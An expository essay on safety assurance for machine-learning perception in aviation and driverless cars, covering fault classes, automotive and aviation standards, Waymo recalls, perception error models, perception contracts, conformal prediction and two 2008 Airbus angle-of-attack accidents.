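Engineers could make an approximate list if they could say which images go with which class of fault. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, try to do this for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They start from three sets of images. The operational design domain contains every image that meets the stated operating conditions. The in-distribution set is a subset of that domain and contains images drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope contains every image on which this network is right.

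These sets define three kinds of "data threat", meaning an input that could make the network fail:

- An image outside the operational design domain, such as a foggy one when the makers specified clear weather, usually points to an interaction fault.
- An image inside the domain but unlike the training data may expose a development fault, such as patchy coverage in the training set.
- An in-distribution error occurs when an image resembles the training data and the network still gets it wrong.

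The mapping is incomplete, as Dario and colleagues acknowledge. Most faults don't correspond to any identifiable set of images, and developers can rarely explain an in-distribution error. The model scope is purely theoretical, because drawing its boundary would require knowing the right answer for every possible image. A developer can therefore know that a network has a design defect without knowing which images will activate it.

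Even defining the outermost boundary takes work. Dario and colleagues defined a domain for a landing aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within set limits on its path and attitude, in clear daylight. They then checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of a public runway dataset against the geometric limits, and only 7,868, about 64 per cent, fell inside. They could not check the weather because the dataset does not record it. They removed the other images before training, then tested a monitor for each kind of threat. This supports the design-defect view in one respect. A simple check during development showed that about a third of the images did not match the intended use, and no voter could have discovered that in flight.

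### What follows from a fault in the design

If the fault is in the weights, nothing breaks when the system fails, so a built-in test for damage will pass before, during and after the wrong output.

A learned error is also present in every copy of the network from the first day. Vanes from one factory wear at different speeds, so a fleet operator can treat the first failure as a warning about the rest. When a network first fails, every aircraft running the same weights already has the fault, including new ones.

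A spare unit carries the same weights, so repairing the error requires a new version of the network. Avižienis and colleagues class maintenance, including any modification made during service, as a development process. This classification has practical consequences for a network because retraining can alter weights throughout it. A version that detects white aircraft on snow may do worse on something the old version handled well, so developers have to verify it again on other scenes as well as snow.

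A failure rate per hour also loses its usual meaning. For a landing system, the chance of an error on a given approach is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each w is the share of approaches flown under some condition, and each p is the chance that the network errs under it. Suppose p is one in a million in ordinary light and one in a hundred when a low sun shines on a wet runway. At an airport where one approach in 10,000 meets a low sun on a wet runway, P is about 2 in a million. Where one approach in 100 does, P is about 101 in a million, or 50 times as high. An airline could move from the lower figure to the higher one by rescheduling its arrivals to sunset, without touching the aircraft. A rate for such a system is meaningful only together with the mix of conditions behind it, and only if somebody has measured p for each condition that matters.

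### How the car standards draw the line

Car manufacturers have separate standards for broken systems and for systems that work as built but not well enough. ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. It covers both worn-out hardware and systematic faults such as programming mistakes, which engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. If a technician loads a network's weights in the wrong format and the computer produces nonsense, ISO 26262 applies. A correctly loaded network that overlooks an overturned truck is harder to classify, because the hardware and the code both work as intended.

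ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this second situation under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its central term, functional insufficiency, means either a gap in the specification, such as no requirement to recognise overturned trucks, or a shortfall in performance, such as missing some overturned trucks despite that requirement. A "triggering condition" is anything in the scene that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, such as a pale truck roof facing the camera in bright sun. Avižienis and colleagues would call this the activation of a dormant fault.

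The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it may drive. They search for the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road testing, and try to show that few remain. Learned errors are particularly hard to handle this way, because a network can fail on a scene its developers would have called ordinary.

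ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued faster than a full ISO standard.) It covers causes of insufficiencies that the older standards barely address, such as gaps in the training data and wrong labels. It also calls for safety requirements on datasets, a reasoned argument that the AI component is safe enough, and monitoring after release.

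### One defect in 672 cars

A recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, is an example of a fleet-wide defect. US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), on a form that includes the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed 672 vehicles and estimated that 100 per cent had the defect. Those vehicles were its entire fleet, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

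On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo told NHTSA that such a collision could happen when four conditions held at once. First, the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface. Second, the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", apparently a rating of how much harm hitting it would do. Third, the pole was in the car's intended path. Fourth, there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided anyway.

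Waymo repaired the fault without replacing any parts. It installed new software on every car between 29 May and 3 June, and the whole fleet had a corrected map by 6 June, 16 days after the collision. The recall covered software in use since March 2022, so the fleet had probably had the fault for much longer than the repair took.

The figure of 100 per cent means that every car had the same software and map, not that every car was likely to hit a pole. Waymo reported one collision and left blank the box for the cause of the defect. The low damage score was only one of the four conditions, and a better map alone might have prevented the crash. The case is good evidence that a perception defect can be in every copy, but it is little evidence of how often such a defect does harm.

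A more recent Waymo defect did show up in several cars at once. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described five of its cars driving past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the defect to prioritising other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so perception may be only part of the explanation. By 29 June, it had updated all its driverless vehicles.

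Eleven more closed-lane incidents occurred after the update, between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles without a final fix, keeping them off freeways in the meantime. In the terms of ISO 21448, Waymo restricted where the system could drive because it had not yet removed the insufficiency. The episode supports the view that such errors are design defects, but it also shows that a developer with access to every car and every recording can fail to correct one at the first attempt.

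### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's concept of learning assurance for aircraft comes close to stating the design-defect view. EASA uses the term for the planned, systematic work by which a developer shows, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the resulting model will also perform well on data it has not seen.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests that match each level of requirements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik et al., 2026) describes EASA's lifecycle as W-shaped, with added steps for learning. Developers specify and check the data, train and verify the model, then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because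 the conversion can introduce errors. Beyond development, EASA's guidance also calls for monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation.

These ideas were still being turned into regulation in late 2026. EASA is working on them under a rulemaking task that its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* describes as a response to the EU AI Act. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on a general framework, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a further proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. When EASA (2026) presented its approach to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, the framework was still a notice of proposed amendment, and the accompanying concept paper was still labelled "Proposed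 Issue 03".

SAE, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are writing a matching industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for the development and assurance of airborne systems that use machine learning. They set up their joint committee in 2019. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from the same month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target, but the standard does not appear to have come out by then. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a volume of supporting information as a draft due in June 2027. A manufacturer that wants to certify a landing camera today therefore has only proposals and drafts to work from.

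### What testing cannot prove

The main objection to the design-defect view is that developers cannot gather enough evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the requirement that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the operational life of all aircraft of one type. That life is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour.

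Their rule that n hours without failure give even odds of another n is a special case of a simple formula. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the chance of a further m hours without failure is

n / (n + m)

After a system has run for some number of hours without failure, the chance that it will run for the same number again without failure is one half. After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of a billion more is about one in 100,000. The test alone therefore gives almost no reason to believe that the system will run that long without failing, though it doesn't show that the system will fail.

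A failure-free test supports a stronger claim about conventional software because engineers examine the software beforehand. If they start out 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, then after n hours without failure the chance of another 10n hours without failure is at least 96 per cent, whatever failure rate a remaining fault might have. The formula above would give 9 per cent. Experience in service can then extend the claim. If the first year brings 100,000 hours without failure, that supports the same claim for the next million hours, and three more tenfold steps without failure would extend it to a billion.

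Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a trained network qualifies for this treatment, and the case against it is arguably stronger than they suggest. The calculation needs a substantial probability that the component has no faults, but developers usually know that a perception network has some. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the best image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark was right only about 91 per cent of the time when they compiled their survey, even though the test images were assumed to come from the same distribution as the training data.

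Running many copies in parallel helps only to a limited extent. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that 1,000 copies would still need more than 100 years to accumulate a billion hours. A fleet as large as Waymo's 4,488 vehicles, running day and night, would need about 25 years. But copies with the same weights, watching similar scenes, provide much less evidence than their total hours suggest. Each new version of the network also weakens the evidence collected with the old one, and a developer that treats learned errors as design defects will release a new version whenever it finds one.

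Supporters can reply that aviation has never relied on testing alone. Valentin and colleagues note that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, already accepts that tests cannot by themselves show the absence of errors. A network needs some substitute for reading the code, and they try to provide one. They study a network that locates the corners of a runway so that software can calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image, and an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

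In one study, researchers broke a network's internal representation of each image patch into combinations of 512 recurring patterns. The training images came from two flight simulators and two sources of satellite pictures. The researchers classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it behaved the same way across all four sources, and as style, such as haze or colour grading, if its behaviour depended on the source. The part of the network that computes the final position gave almost all of its weight to content.

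This is better evidence than a test score because it bears on why the network gets the right answer, not only how often. It excludes one kind of design defect, a network that relies heavily on the look of a particular image source. It comes nowhere near the 95 per cent confidence that there are no faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation needs. None of the four image sources was a camera on an aircraft, so a pattern that is stable across all of them could still change when the camera is behind a wet windscreen.

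## The case for a separate statistical model of perception errors

In the error-model view, the safety argument depends mainly on measuring a network's errors under each condition. Engineers still treat the network as a sensor whose errors the rest of the system must handle, but they collect its mistakes and fit a statistical model to them instead of describing the error as a bias, a drift or a spike.

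### Fitting a model to a network's mistakes

The basic equation is the one for a healthy sensor with lists of objects in place of single readings:

perceived world = true world + error

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) proposed building a "perception error model" from this equation. The model needs no camera images. It takes the true list of objects around a car and returns the list that the car's perception system would probably have produced, with some objects missing and others out of place. In *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Haghighi, Wang and colleagues (2024) call such models object-based. Engineers use them to test planning and control, but testing the perception system itself requires a simulator that generates images or lidar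 points.

The 2020 models were made by hand. Three years later, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted one to recorded data. They took nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, in which annotators had marked the true objects twice a second. They replayed the recordings through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, and compared its output with the annotations in four steps:

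1. Pair each true object with a perceived one, allowing at most 10 metres between them. A true object without a partner is a miss.
2. Sort the objects into cells by distance (rings 10 metres wide), angle (sectors of 30 degrees) and how much of the object is visible (four levels).
3. In each cell, count how often a detected object is still detected at the next step, and how often a missed one stays missed.
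4. For the detected objects in each cell, fit a normal distribution to the position error, measured as the ratio of perceived to true distance and the difference in angle.

Step 3 gives two probabilities per cell, and step 4 gives five numbers (two means, two spreads and a correlation). Some cells contain few objects or none, so the fitting procedure pulls their values towards those of neighbouring cells.

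Suppose the cell for half-hidden pedestrians 50 metres ahead has a 5 per cent chance of losing a detected pedestrian at the next step and a 70 per cent chance of missing a lost one again. Misses then come in runs, which a single miss rate would not show. Suppose also that the mean distance ratio is 1.04, so the system typically places these pedestrians at 52 metres. This is a classical bias, except that it changes from cell to cell.

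### Driving with simulated errors

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model for a front camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They connected each model to Apollo's driving software in a simulator and ran three scenarios 500 times each. In one, a pedestrian steps into the road in front of the car. In another, the car follows a slower vehicle to a traffic light. The third combines the two. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they consider as bad as a collision.

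| Sensors | Pedestrian | Slower vehicle | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model failed with the pedestrian because its position errors were so large that the driving software did not predict the collision. It detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, so anyone comparing the three set-ups by detection rate alone would have rated them about equal in this scenario.

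Earlier experiments with hand-made models had instead suggested that timing mattered more. When Piazzoni and colleagues made a simulated car lose sight of the vehicle ahead at random, collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75 per cent, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Position noise of up to 12 per cent of the distance barely affected how the car treated a pedestrian. This may conflict with the later result partly because the hand-made noise was centred on the true position, while a fitted model's errors can all be in the same direction. The two experiments also used different versions of Apollo, so their results are only loosely comparable.

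The fitted model has two limitations that matter for aircraft. It attaches errors only to objects that exist, so it never produces a phantom aircraft on an empty runway. It is also hard to validate. Piazzoni and colleagues consider a model valid if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system, and checking this for a model fitted to real data would require physical tests.

Perception systems also work in stages, and an error in one stage can cause errors in the next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model this with an error rate that rises after each upstream error and then decays. In one of their numerical examples, two detectors each make 0.2 errors per unit of time, and the localisation stage after them makes 0.5 of its own. Each detector error causes 0.3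 localisation errors on average. The total localisation error rate is therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and about a fifth of these errors come from the detectors.

They tested the method in a driving simulator, using the first 180 seconds of each run to predict the number of errors in the last 20. In constant weather, their model did about as well as standard reliability models, which ignore the links between stages. When snow, rain or fog came and went, it did clearly better. However, they injected the detection errors themselves, at rates based on studies from 2020 and 2021 (60 per cent of detections lost in fog, for example). The test therefore supports their account of how errors spread, but it doesn't measure how often a detector fails in fog.

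### Bounds that depend on the state

An error model gives probabilities, but a proof of safety usually needs a limit. If f is the perception system and x is the true quantity, the limit has the form

|f(image) − x| ≤ ε(x)

The perception error ε depends on the state x. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) contrasts the sensor noise in control textbooks with the "wildly biased, state-dependent errors" of computer vision.

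Suppose a camera estimates an aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centreline, with an error of up to ε(x), which is 1 metre for every 200 metres of distance x to the runway. The controller keeps the estimated offset within 2 metres of zero, so the true offset can reach 2 + ε(x) metres. The last three columns show the worst offset a designer would calculate using the bound that varies with distance and using two constant bounds.

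| Distance | Largest error | Permitted offset | Varying bound | Constant 10 m | Constant 1 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 m | 10 m | 25 m | 12 m | 12 m | 3 m |
| 1,000 m | 5 m | 13 m | 7 m | 12 m | 3 m |
| 200 m | 1 m | 4 m | 3 m | 12 m | 3 m |

With the varying bound, the aircraft stays within the permitted offset at all three distances. The constant bound of 10 metres is correct but can't be used to show that the landing is safe, because it allows for an offset of 12 metres at a point where only 4 are permitted. A designer who tested the camera only near the runway might instead choose a bound of 1 metre, which is unsafe. If a hill reduced the permitted offset at 1,000 metres to 6 metres, the designer would still calculate an offset of 3 metres and approve the approach, although the aircraft could be 7 metres off.

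Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, show one way to obtain a varying bound. They call the combination of a learned perception map and a bound on its error a "virtual sensor". Near a training example, the error is at most

error at the example + S × distance from the example

where S is the fastest rate at which the error changes nearby. If the error at one training position is 0.3 metres and S is 0.05, the error 10 metres away is at most 0.8 metres. To estimate S, they sample densely around each training position, take the steepest change observed and add a margin.

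Since the bound holds only near the training data, the controller has to keep the vehicle there. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) turns this into a condition that a designer can check in advance. For example, if the bound holds within 10 metres of a reference point, the planned path may go 6 metres from that point and wind may add 1 metre. If each metre of perception error can add another 4 metres, an error bound of 0.5 metres brings the total to 9 and the guarantee holds, but a bound of 1 metre brings it to 11 and the guarantee fails.

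The number of samples needed for dense sampling grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the vehicle. With ten steps in each direction, a vehicle described by two numbers needs 100 samples around each training position, while an aircraft described by six needs a million. The basic theory also treats the image as a function of the vehicle's state alone, so it doesn't account for conditions such as a low sun or a wet runway.

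### Perception contracts

Chiao Hsieh, Sayan Mitra and others developed a related method, the perception contract, which allows for such conditions. A contract assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings, and it must meet two requirements. Conformance means that the real system's reading at x falls inside M(x) in every environment the contract covers. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whatever readings it receives from those sets. If both hold, the real system is safe, and showing this doesn't require analysing the network's weights.

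The earliest contracts were for lane keeping. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, built one for a simulated aircraft that starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown and lands by camera. They varied the ambient brightness and the sun's angle, collected 40,000 samples, and fitted each M(x) as a ball around the typical reading, large enough to hold at least 90 per cent of readings. An algorithm then computed every position the aircraft could reach under the contract. If any of those positions broke the safety requirement, the algorithm discarded the lighting conditions with the largest errors, divided the starting positions into smaller groups, and repeated the computation.

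After 12 rounds, the method had identified a set of lighting conditions in which the aircraft would always land safely if the camera system satisfied the contract. Li and colleagues ran 30 simulated landings under those conditions, and all 30 met the requirement. Eight of ten landings under the discarded conditions violated it. One discarded region was surprising because its ambient light was close to normal. The sun there was at roughly 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, and glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the runway's key points. The system worked reliably at the same sun angles in dimmer ambient light. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle would therefore have either missed the problem or excluded good conditions.

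The weak point is conformance, because the proof requires every reading to fall within the contract, and about 1.4 per cent of readings in the 30 successful landings did not. One landing left the region the algorithm had computed as reachable, though it stayed within the safety requirement. Showing that at most one reading in a million breaks a contract, with the 99.9 per cent confidence that Li and colleagues used, would take about 7 million independent samples with no violations. Even then, the result would apply only to the mix of conditions sampled.

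A contract is also awkward to use in flight, because it starts from the true state, which the aircraft doesn't know. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead goes from a reading to the set of states that could have produced it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) adds a controller that acts on the riskiest state in that set. In the example above, a reading of 3 metres to the right at a distance of 1,000 metres could come from a true offset of up to 8 metres, so if there were a hill on the right, the controller would steer as if the offset were 8 metres. Here too, the evidence for conformance comes from data rather than a proof.

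### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee but makes far fewer assumptions about the network. Suppose a developer tests a runway detector on 99 images not used to train it and ranks the 99 errors by size. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors. If that error is 4 pixels, an interval extending 4 pixels either side of each new prediction will contain the true value at least 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds however accurate the network is, but a less accurate network gets wider intervals.

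Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction to camera-based landing. In the system they consider, a detector draws a box around the runway, software crops the image to the box, and a second network finds the runway's corners inside it. A box that cuts off part of the runway can remove corners, and a position calculated from fewer than three corners is unreliable. They therefore used conformal prediction to widen the box so that it would contain the whole runway at a chosen rate.

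For 90 per cent coverage of the whole box, each of its four sides needs 97.5 per cent, so that the four chances of failure add up to at most 10 per cent. Zouzou and colleagues tried margins of a fixed number of pixels and margins proportional to the size of the box. A proportional margin of 10 per cent adds 4 pixels on each side of a distant runway 40 pixels wide, and 40 pixels on each side of a near one 400 pixels wide. A fixed margin has the same drawback as the constant bound on an aircraft's offset, because both use a single number for every distance.

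Wider boxes can also make the corners harder to locate precisely, because the crop may include too much background. Zouzou and colleagues therefore introduced a score that counts a detection as correct only if the box contains the entire runway and still fits it reasonably well. They conclude that conformal prediction can make runway detection more reliable. Dario and colleagues list conformal prediction among the methods a run-time monitor could use to discard outputs that are too uncertain. Its coverage does not depend on the network's own uncertainty estimate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports that a runway network's estimate can be too low even on ordinary images.

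The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the old and new images could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. This assumption fails when images come from airports or weather that the developer never sampled, or from a camera that has aged since calibration.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90 per cent is an average over all images. Suppose 5 per cent of images have a low sun. Coverage could be 14 per cent on those images and 94 per cent on the rest, and the average would still be 90 per cent. The average also doesn't show whether every approach has a few bad frames or one approach in ten is bad from start to finish. Adding a margin doesn't help when the detector misses the runway entirely, because there is no box to widen.

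### Conditions the model leaves out

Error models, contracts and conformal margins all depend on which conditions the developers recorded. The scene determines a network's error, but the error looks random in an error model because the model omits most of the scene and treats the effects of what it omits as chance. Piazzoni and colleagues record distance, angle and visibility in their cells, but not weather, colour or object type.

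If the network in the earlier example misses nine in ten white aircraft on snow, and these make up one in a thousand of the recorded aircraft, they raise the average miss rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. A simulation based on that average would scatter the extra misses over aircraft of every colour at every airport, where most would do little harm. In service, they would all occur at snowy airports, probably over many consecutive frames. A developer could solve this particular problem by adding a cell for snow, but only if they already suspected it.

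A model that fits the recorded conditions very closely can make performance worse when conditions change. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove that there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. An estimator tuned for the smallest average error under the learned noise statistics tends to perform poorly when the real statistics differ. Training on more varied data makes it more robust but less accurate in normal conditions. To choose a balance between the two, an engineer needs some idea of how far real conditions will differ from the recorded ones.

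### High scores and crashes

A planner can also crash the vehicle because of errors that are ordinary under an accurate model. Common perception scores give little weight to an error's effect on the vehicle. A box that places a car 2 metres too near may overlap the true box as much as one that places it 2 metres too far, but only the second tends to make the planner brake late.

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, deliberately looked for the worst cases. They fitted an error model to a leading camera and lidar detector, then adjusted a simulated driving system until it had no collisions in any of five scenarios, each tested with 100 random samples from the model. They then searched for errors that would still cause a crash. First, they hid each nearby vehicle in turn to find out which ones mattered, and shortened the hidden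 period to the minimum that led to a collision. Then they restored detections and added small position errors, keeping each change that raised the perception score without preventing the crash.

In a left turn across traffic, Sadeghi and colleagues' search found a crash with one missed detection, 389 correct ones and an average position error of 6 centimetres, for a perception score of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the crashes they found had scores above the 99th percentile of the detector's results on real recordings. They also tried a score that penalises long unbroken gaps in detection, which should match a planner's needs better, but the search still found crashes with high scores. The errors caused crashes because they were concentrated in the moments when the two vehicles were close.

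Under the error model, these error sequences were about as likely as the top 5 per cent of real sequences. But small random changes to them usually removed the crash. The danger depends on the total probability of all such sequences, which Sadeghi and colleagues say nobody can compute in practice. The 100 crash-free samples provide little reassurance, because a system that crashes in 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend adding a search for worst cases to random sampling, partly because the crashes it finds can expose fixable weaknesses in the planner.

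## Whether real sensor faults are as simple as the fault models

Real sensor faults can be messier than the textbook formulas for them, yet opponents of treating a network as a sensor usually compare errors from real networks with faults from those formulas. In two Airbus accidents in 2008, the flight control computers used wrong angle-of-attack readings even though they had three sensors to compare.

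### A number under the wrong label

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

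After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau attributed the accident to a failure in one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, combined with a flaw in the aircraft's flight control software (*In-flight upset*, 2011). These units send measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack to other systems, each with a label that identifies the quantity. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, unit 1 began to mix false values into its output, probably because its processor was attaching one quantity's value to another's label. For instance, an altitude could go out labelled as an angle of attack.

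These false values were spikes, which are on the classical fault list. But a textbook spike is a random disturbance, and many of these were probably genuine values of a different quantity. They affected every kind of measurement the unit sent, and the unit marked the false air data as valid. Its range check ran too early in the processing to catch the spikes, and most of them, including those in angle of attack, were within the permitted range anyway. The pilots received false stall and overspeed warnings, but no message to switch off unit 1's air data.

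### How the spikes got past three sensors

A middle-of-three voter would have excluded the spikes. Airbus used one for most measurements on the A330 but not for angle of attack, because of where the vanes are. Vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can have similar errors, and the voter would then reject the left vane's reading even if it was the most accurate.

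The computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2 and limited how fast that average could change. They also compared each of the three vanes with the middle value 25 times a second. If a vane stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, the computers rejected air data from its unit for the rest of the flight. Because that check took time to act, the computers also went back to the last good average as soon as vane 1 or 2 strayed too far, and held it for 1.2 seconds.

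Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old value during a manoeuvre. After that, the computers accepted one new average without limiting its change or comparing the vanes first. This was normally safe because a lasting fault would already have failed the one-second check and a brief one would have ended. The logic failed if a fault went away and then came back just as the 1.2 seconds ended.

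The table shows how this happened in the first pitch-down, using values from Airbus's simulation of the event.

| Time since first spike | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Computers' action | Angle used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before it | 2.3° | 2.3° | Average the two vanes | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | Hold the last good average | 2.3° |
| 1.0 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Keep holding it | 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Accept one unchecked average | 26° |
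| 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Limit the rate of change | Falling slowly from 26° |

Neither spike lasted a full second, so the one-second check never triggered. The rate limit, meant to keep sudden errors out, slowed the return to the correct value.

At 26 degrees the aircraft would have been close to a stall or in one, so two protective functions moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, one adding 4 degrees and the other 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the pitch. A larger spike would have done less harm. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, which would have required a reading above 57.7 degrees from vane 1, the computers would have switched off the function that added the 4 degrees.

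### What the designers had considered

Airbus added the 1.2-second hold to fix an earlier problem. It had first given the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, the same angle-of-attack logic as the A320. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct reading from vane 1. Airbus redesigned the logic to handle this case, and the new version contained the flaw.

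In their safety assessment, the designers also considered a false high angle of attack that would cause a nose-down command the crew could not counteract. They classed it as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. They considered a runaway reading and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the logic could handle any failure of one unit. They knew that angle-of-attack spikes could occur on many flights, but in their experience any one flight had very few.

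They also relied on the unit manufacturer's failure mode and effects analysis, a standard document that lists the ways equipment can fail and the consequences. The analysis did not mention repeated spikes. Its "indeterminate output" category was broad enough to cover them but too vague to suggest a test.

A fault list can therefore include the right kind of fault but omit the pattern that causes an accident. At 25 readings a second, one vane produces 50 readings in two seconds. If each reading can be either right or wrong, there are 2⁵⁰ possible patterns, or about a thousand trillion, and more if the size of each error also varies.

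Most of those patterns make no difference to a given piece of software, and the ATSB thinks a systematic search would probably have found the flaw. Engineers could have tried every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, and especially at the switch from one mode to another, because the algorithm was small and had few modes. A network with millions of weights has no comparably short list of modes to test.

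Simple checks would also have helped. The ATSB mentions range checks on the incoming values, rate limits on each vane, and a comparison of angle of attack with pitch. Airbus did not include them because it knew of no failure that required them. A general requirement to withstand any failure of one unit might not have led Airbus to add them, since the designers already believed they had met it. A specific requirement to withstand repeated spikes would have worked, but someone would have had to think of the problem first. The ATSB warns designers that such units can produce wrong data in "patterns not previously experienced".

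The flawed logic had been in service since 1992. The ATSB notes that this was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Certification guidance allowed between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour for hazardous effects, so the record met the requirement. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the upper end would exceed the limit.

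The accident needed both a rare failure and unlucky timing. Investigators know of only three cases of the spike failure in over 128 million hours of unit operation. The first was in September 2006, when the same unit on the same aircraft produced false stall warnings for half an hour without affecting the flight path.

Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold. According to the ATSB (2011), the revised logic still averages vanes 1 and 2, but it also monitors each vane's readings for inconsistency or oscillation and rejects the unit for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem. Before the new software was ready, pilots received a procedure for switching off a failing unit. In the third case, in December 2008, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down.

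### Two vanes frozen together

The second accident involved a simpler fault. On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew were carrying out in-flight checks. Albright (2016), a case study for pilots, reproduces long extracts from the report by the BEA, the French investigation bureau.

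Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of the three. The water froze at about 32,000 feet. The vanes on those two sensors stuck within two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and stayed there until the crash 40 minutes later. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation, heaters warmed the vanes but not the inside of the sensors, where the ice formed.

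Each vane was stuck at one value, as in a textbook fault, but the two values were nearly equal and normal for cruise. The aircraft's monitoring did not warn the crew. Once the true angle rose, the only correct reading would differ from the others.

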